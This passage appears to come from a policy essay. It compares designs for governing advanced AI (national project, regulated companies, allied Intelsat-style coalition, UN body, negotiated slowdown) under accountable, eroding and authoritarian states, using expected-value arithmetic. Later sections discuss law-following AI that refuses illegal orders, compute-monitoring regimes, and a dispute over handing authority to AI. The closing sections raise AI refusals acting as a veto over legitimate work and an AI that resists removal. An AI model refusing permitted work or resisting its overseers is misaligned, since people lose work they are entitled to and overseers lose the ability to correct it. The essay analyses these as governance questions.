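The table compares five designs under three kinds of lead state, meaning the state with most of the AI. In an accountable state, courts, a legislature, a free press and elections can all check the leaders. In an eroding state, the leaders can still lose an election, but the other checks are getting weaker, which is roughly how V-Dem's experts saw the United States in 2025. In an authoritarian state, nobody can remove the leaders peacefully. A design holds up if people outside the leader's circle could still stop a serious abuse of the AI.

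| Design | Accountable | Eroding | Authoritarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| One national project | Works, with one place to secure, oversee and pause | Fails early | Fails completely |
| Several private companies under regulation | Works, with some racing | Holds for a while, because companies can refuse and sue | Mostly fails |
| Coalition of allies with shared control | Works, but slowly | Holds if allies use their votes | Holds until the leader seizes the data centers |
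| International body | Would work, but is very hard to create | Holds if it is already running | Gives some protection abroad and little at home |
| Negotiated slowdown | Works if rivals can verify it | Holds while inspectors can get in | Partly holds, because rivals still enforce it |

These are judgments, and they assume that somebody set up each design while the state was accountable. A leader already dismantling checks would build a worse version of any of these designs.

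### Why the designs differ

A national project has advantages under an accountable government. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, expects a single project to reduce racing between Western companies. It might also make the models harder to steal, though China would probably try harder to steal them. But it would remove the rival companies that have the skills and the motive to expose wrongdoing. It would also be tied more closely to the White House than five companies could be, and in an eroding state those ties would give an authoritarian leader control of the project. Davidson and colleagues add that outsiders could hardly audit a project far ahead of everyone else.

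When several private companies build advanced AI, an accountable legislature writes the rules and the courts hear appeals. American oversight in 2026 was less formal. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reports that Amazon took its concerns about a model to the Treasury secretary, who was already involved because large banks planned to use Anthropic's Mythos. Officials can easily abuse such improvised oversight because they have no published standard to meet. In an eroding democracy, companies can still go to court, as Anthropic did, but the government can take its business to a more willing company. An authoritarian government can threaten all the companies at once.

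Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) has the most detailed design for shared control. The design is modeled on Intelsat, the international organization that set up the first global communications satellite network. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes and decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as which goals to train the AI to follow and when to release it, would need two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore need the support of at least five of its eight allies, and any four allies could block a major decision.

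The founders would also split the encrypted model among themselves, and each would have access to switches that shut down the project's data centers, half of which would be in the United States.

This design holds up well if democracy erodes in one founding country. If each ally has a 24 percent chance of starting a serious decline within ten years, the average rate for democracies since 1993, and the declines are independent, the chance that at least five of the eight decline is about 2 percent. It rises to 24 percent if they always decline together. It seems more likely that healthy allies would give in to American pressure, since Japan and South Korea depend on American protection. The design would only delay an authoritarian American leader, because soldiers can occupy a data center and disconnect a switch. A model also has to be decrypted to run, so splitting it protects a stored copy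 much better than a running one.

An international body led by the United Nations would be more legitimate than a club of nine, but it would also give autocracies more say and could stall in the Security Council. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join a multilateral project. An established body could outvote a lead state that was becoming less accountable, unless that state left and kept the data centers on its territory. If the lead state became authoritarian, the other members would have good reason to stop it from dominating them, but many of them would not care what it did to its own dissidents.

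A negotiated slowdown limits how powerful the AI gets, whoever controls it. People inside the laboratories now want something similar because they see a race that no company can safely slow on its own, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a proposal for the United States to pause frontier development for a month once AI crosses set thresholds and draft treaties with other countries during the pause, though a month is very little time for that.

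A slowdown enforced by rival states is the plan weakened least when a government stops being accountable, because rivals have the same reason to enforce it whether or not the lead state is a democracy. But an authoritarian state could bar inspectors from its military sites, and a slowdown would leave it free to use the AI it already has. Facial recognition, which is far from advanced AI, already seems to reduce unrest in China.

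### How much risk is worth taking

Concentrating AI in one government pays off only if that government is likely enough to stay accountable. Suppose a national project gains G, compared with leaving AI to several regulated companies, if the government stays accountable, and loses L if it doesn't. If the chance of the bad case is p, the expected result is:

(1 − p) × G − p × L

This is positive only when p is below G/(G + L). With G = 10 and L = 40, the threshold is 20 percent. At a p of 10 percent the project is worth 9 − 4 = 5, and at 30 percent it is worth 7 − 12 = −5. The units are arbitrary, since only the ratio of G to L affects the threshold.

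| G | L | Concentration pays if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | 43% |
| 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 10 | 40 | 20% |
| 10 | 90 | 10% |
| 10 | 190 | 5% |

Someone who expects companies racing to build AI to lose control of it will choose a large G. Someone who thinks a leader with superintelligence could stay in power forever will choose a very large L, and may find even a healthy democracy too risky.

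The chance p also grows with time. Declining democracies have broken down at a rate of about 12 percent a year since 1993, and at that rate a project would pass the 20 percent threshold in its second year. The rate must be lower for a country as rich as the United States, but at 3 percent a year a project would still pass the threshold in its eighth year. Estimates of p based on breakdown rates are too low, because a government can escape its courts and legislature long before it breaks down as a democracy.

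The project may itself make the bad case more likely. Say an unaccountable government would cost 20 even without concentrated AI, and that the chance of getting one is 10 percent if there is no project. If the project raises that chance to p, its value becomes:

(1 − p) × 10 − p × 40 − (p − 0.10) × 20

This reaches zero when p is about 17 percent. So a project that looked comfortably worthwhile at 10 percent stops being worthwhile if its own secrecy and haste add seven points to the risk.

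The same arithmetic supports the claim that a weakened democracy is still a better holder of AI than an autocracy, when the two are compared directly. If a weakened democracy has a 30 percent chance of becoming as bad as an autocracy that already can't be removed, it is the better of the two.

But this doesn't justify a national project, because the AI could also stay with several companies in the same democracy. With p at 30 percent, G at 10 and L at 40, the project does worse than the companies by 5. The project could still be better if it reduces the chance that a rival autocracy wins the race. If the rival would win under the companies with probability q, causing a loss of 40, and the project would remove this danger entirely, the project is better when 40 × q is more than 5, or q is above 12.5 percent. If the project only halves the danger, q must be above 25 percent. If it removes the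 danger entirely but p is 50 percent, q must be above 37.5 percent.

Defenders of a national project therefore have to show that it would greatly reduce the autocracy's chance of winning. Forethought doubted this in a 2024 note, because China would speed up in response and try harder to steal the models. The American lead in compute also suggests that q isn't very high to begin with. Forethought tentatively concluded that centralizing would do more harm than good. On these numbers, that seems right for a democracy that is still getting worse, though a national project could be worth it for one that is clearly recovering.

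### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Any of the five designs would be safer if the AI refused to help a leader break the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law should require AI agents in government and other high-stakes settings to refuse illegal orders. The agents would be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. The paper calls agents without this limit "AI henchmen".

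Proponents of designing AI agents to obey the law argue that suing afterward is a weak remedy against a government, because legal immunities often protect officials and the state. Earlier scholars assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code, but today's models can read statutes and court rulings directly, and future agents could consult a lawyer in a hard case. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the proposal extends an old principle of agency law, under which people who act for someone else still have to obey the law. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025), O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan add that governments should verify that agents obey the law before giving them any power, including by testing whether they refuse illegal orders.

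Plans that rely on AI following the law have a weak point, because most backsliding is legal. In Morland, the invented country whose prime minister captured its courts step by step, a law-following AI would have helped draft the bill that retired a third of the senior judges, then accepted the new judges' rulings as law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) also warns that an act that is harmless when a person does it may be harmful at an AI's speed and scale. For example, listening to a conversation in the street is legal, and it may also be legal for an AI to record every conversation in the street.

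Law-following AI would be most useful at the end of democratic backsliding, when a leader who has lost an election orders the army to keep him in office, because that order is plainly illegal. This seems a good enough reason to want it, even though it would do little about the backsliding in the years before.

### Rules, suppliers and overseers

Governments could also publish rules for their own use of AI. Davidson and colleagues suggest, among other things, that government AI should not serve partisan interests and that no one should be able to command enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders to military AI might have to pass through several officials or be approved by several senior ones, perhaps with a judge able to veto them. The AI could alert outsiders if someone asked for help with a coup.

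Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, opens *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026) with James Madison's question about whether anyone could trust written rules, or "parchment barriers," against people who want power. Davidson and colleagues answer that a government can't change a supplier's contract terms on its own. That is true, but the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic change its terms, punished it for refusing, and made a deal with OpenAI. A statute would be stronger because it would bind the government and every supplier.

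Buying from several suppliers lets each company's systems monitor the others', but only if the suppliers are independent. Davidson and colleagues point out that contractors who all build on one company's model would share its flaws and any loyalty hidden in it. Having several suppliers also does less to restrain a government, as the Pentagon's deal with OpenAI showed.

For legislatures, Davidson and colleagues recommend technical staff and briefings for members of all the major parties. Briefing every party may be more important than it sounds, because majorities seldom investigate their own leader, and the governing party had a majority in 20 of the 22 backsliding countries Kaufman studied. A rule that let the minority party read the usage logs of military AI without the chair's permission would work even if the majority refused to investigate, until the majority repealed it. The new Democratic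 majorities in Congress could propose such a rule in 2027, though it would help their party less than it would have in 2025, when they were in the minority. President Trump could veto it.

Courts can act only on the cases that reach them, and people rarely sue over surveillance they don't know about. An independent auditor who regularly reads usage logs would help courts act on such surveillance, at least while judges are willing to rule against the government.

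### Expiry dates, allies and conditions

Expiry clauses keep p low by shortening the time in which things can go wrong. Forethought's Intelsat design is explicitly temporary, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. A yearly risk of 3 percent adds up to 14 percent over five years, which is under the 20 percent threshold, but to 26 percent over ten.

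If a government power has an expiry date, a deadlocked legislature ends it by doing nothing, whereas under a permanent law the same deadlock keeps the power in place. But a captured majority would keep renewing it. An expiry date also works only if someone can still make the government obey it, which might not be possible once the government has superintelligence. The power would have to expire before the AI became that capable, and nobody knows how to set such a date.

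In the Intelsat design, allies hold votes and switches that can shut down the data centers. A major advantage is that an American president can't replace the people who hold them. Japanese voters, for example, choose their own government. The drawback is that if any of the nine founders can shut the data centers down, the least responsible of them can too.

Countries could also make aid or chip exports conditional on democratic standards. The European Union did something similar when it withheld €16 billion from Hungary over breaches of the rule of law. This did not force Orbán to change course, and he stayed in office until voters removed him, although it gave Hungarians a reason to replace him. Chips might give more leverage than money, since few countries can make good ones. V-Dem's democracy ratings would come out too slowly to serve as the condition.

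Conditions like these face two bigger objections. The first is that they work on customers, and the lead state is the main supplier, so only the few countries that make chips and chipmaking machines could impose them on Washington. The second is that they would drive away autocracies whose cooperation on safety everyone needs. Forethought's design avoids the second problem by offering any non-member that stops training frontier models, whatever its form of government, cheap access to the AI, a share of the profits and a promise to respect its sovereignty. This is defensible, but it means China could be in good standing while it spies on its own citizens.

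### A state strong enough to stop AI

Many of these safeguards make a government slower or weaker, which alarms people who mainly fear that humans will lose control of AI. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks what governments would need in order to halt dangerous AI development and how they might lose that ability.

Governments that agreed to limit AI training would have to find the world's AI chips, move all but small clusters into monitored data centers, and check that nobody trained a model above a set amount of compute. They would also have to restrict research that lets developers train powerful models with less compute, and prove to their rivals that they were doing all this. The limits would have to take effect before anyone trained a dangerous model, because training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running one takes only a few. Once a model is trained,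 its developer can't prove that every copy is gone.

Progress in algorithms makes this harder each year. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. Nobody knows where the point of no return is, so Barnett recommends acting early.

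Morland's prime minister would find these powers useful. Enforcing the research limits might involve regularly interviewing scientists. Barnett also wants chips that work only while they report their location, and wants small buyers to rent computing power from large cloud companies instead of owning chips. A government that controlled those companies could quickly cut off an opposition newspaper's computing power.

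Still, the conflict is smaller if governments act early. Detecting large training runs means monitoring a few enormous data centers, which reveals little about what ordinary people do. If dangerous models already exist, governments have to monitor how people use AI, even on small clusters, which is a much more intrusive power. People who fear a backsliding government therefore have a reason to support limits on training now. Barnett's regime would also involve inspections by other countries, as the START nuclear treaties did for the United States and the Soviet Union, and foreign inspectors make it harder for a leader to run a secret project. A numerical limit that applied equally to every company and to the government's own laboratories would help, because officials couldn't trade exemptions for favors.

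Weakening the state can also leave unelected companies in charge. Barnett expects AI companies to gain political power, lobby against restraint and perhaps use their own AI to persuade the public. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, called control of AI by a few companies the "number two problem" after the existential risks, according to Fortune (2026). *AGI and World Government* goes further, arguing that if one project got far enough ahead, it could become something like a world government. Corporate boards have never had to restrain that kind of power, and a chief executive could win the board over or ignore it.

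Its answer is a government-led project that includes several governments. Including several governments is the more persuasive half for a reader who has just seen Washington punish a company for refusing "all lawful uses". The companies accept some public control. By July 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all called in writing for regulation of frontier AI, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

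### Whether AI should hold power itself

If neither governments nor companies can safely hold control of advanced AI, somebody will suggest letting the AI decide. This became a public dispute in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that people will want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", and noted his view that people should stay in charge in many other cases, even if they make worse decisions than AI would.

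The argument for handing control to AI is clearest with self-driving cars. If they are shown to kill fewer people than human drivers, insisting on human drivers means more people die. Other AI leaders objected to extending this argument to society. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not accept a "handover", and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

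Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it finish a task, such as designing a drug, and said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He accused rivals of posturing while building the same kind of products. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report. The two sides may be closer than they sound, since they all say people should stay in control while selling systems that do more and more without people.

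Amodei's distinction works for drug design but is less clear inside a government. An AI that decides which companies' licenses to review is completing a task but also using state power. An accountable government can take the job back if the AI does it badly. In an eroding democracy, a minister can blame the AI for a decision the minister wanted. In an authoritarian state, "legitimate democratic processes" no longer exist, so an AI that held power would serve whoever trained it. If it also resisted that person, nobody could remove it.

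Law-following AI already has a little of this power, because it can refuse tasks. Most people who reject a handover would probably accept this, since an official can still do the job by hand. But if agencies come to depend on AI for nearly all their work, a refusal would be close to a veto, and it could block a reformer as easily as a would-be autocrat. When Poland's captured Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the Pegasus inquiry, a law-following AI working for that inquiry would have had to decide whether the ruling counted as law.
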